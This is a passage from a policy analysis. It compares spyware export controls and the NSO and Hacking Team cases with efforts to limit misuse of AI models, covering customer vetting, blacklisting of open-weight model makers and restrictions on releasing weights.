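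Hacking Team and NSO could both cut off abusive customers, but mostly did so when outsiders forced them to. AI developers have less money at stake in any one customer, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still supports outside checks on how they vet users and publishing how many they refuse and cut off. The lack of such figures is the main reason nobody can measure displacement among spyware buyers. Researchers would also need an agreed definition of misuse, and SIPRI points to the lack of international norms on what counts as misuse of AI in security.

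**Blacklisting the makers of free models.** The evidence gives very little support to blacklisting as a way of limiting access to a model. Blacklisting hurt NSO because lenders, employees and customers avoided it. But Z.ai had been on the Entity List for about 17 months when it released GLM-5.2, and its shares rose by as much as 42 per cent in one day in June. A listing also doesn't stop people from downloading its model.

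Only a rule that restricted model weights before their release could keep a free substitute off the market, and no spyware control sets a precedent for such a rule. China, the country that would matter most, is outside the Wassenaar system. An American ban on publishing weights would have kept Ergo off the market but not the stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.
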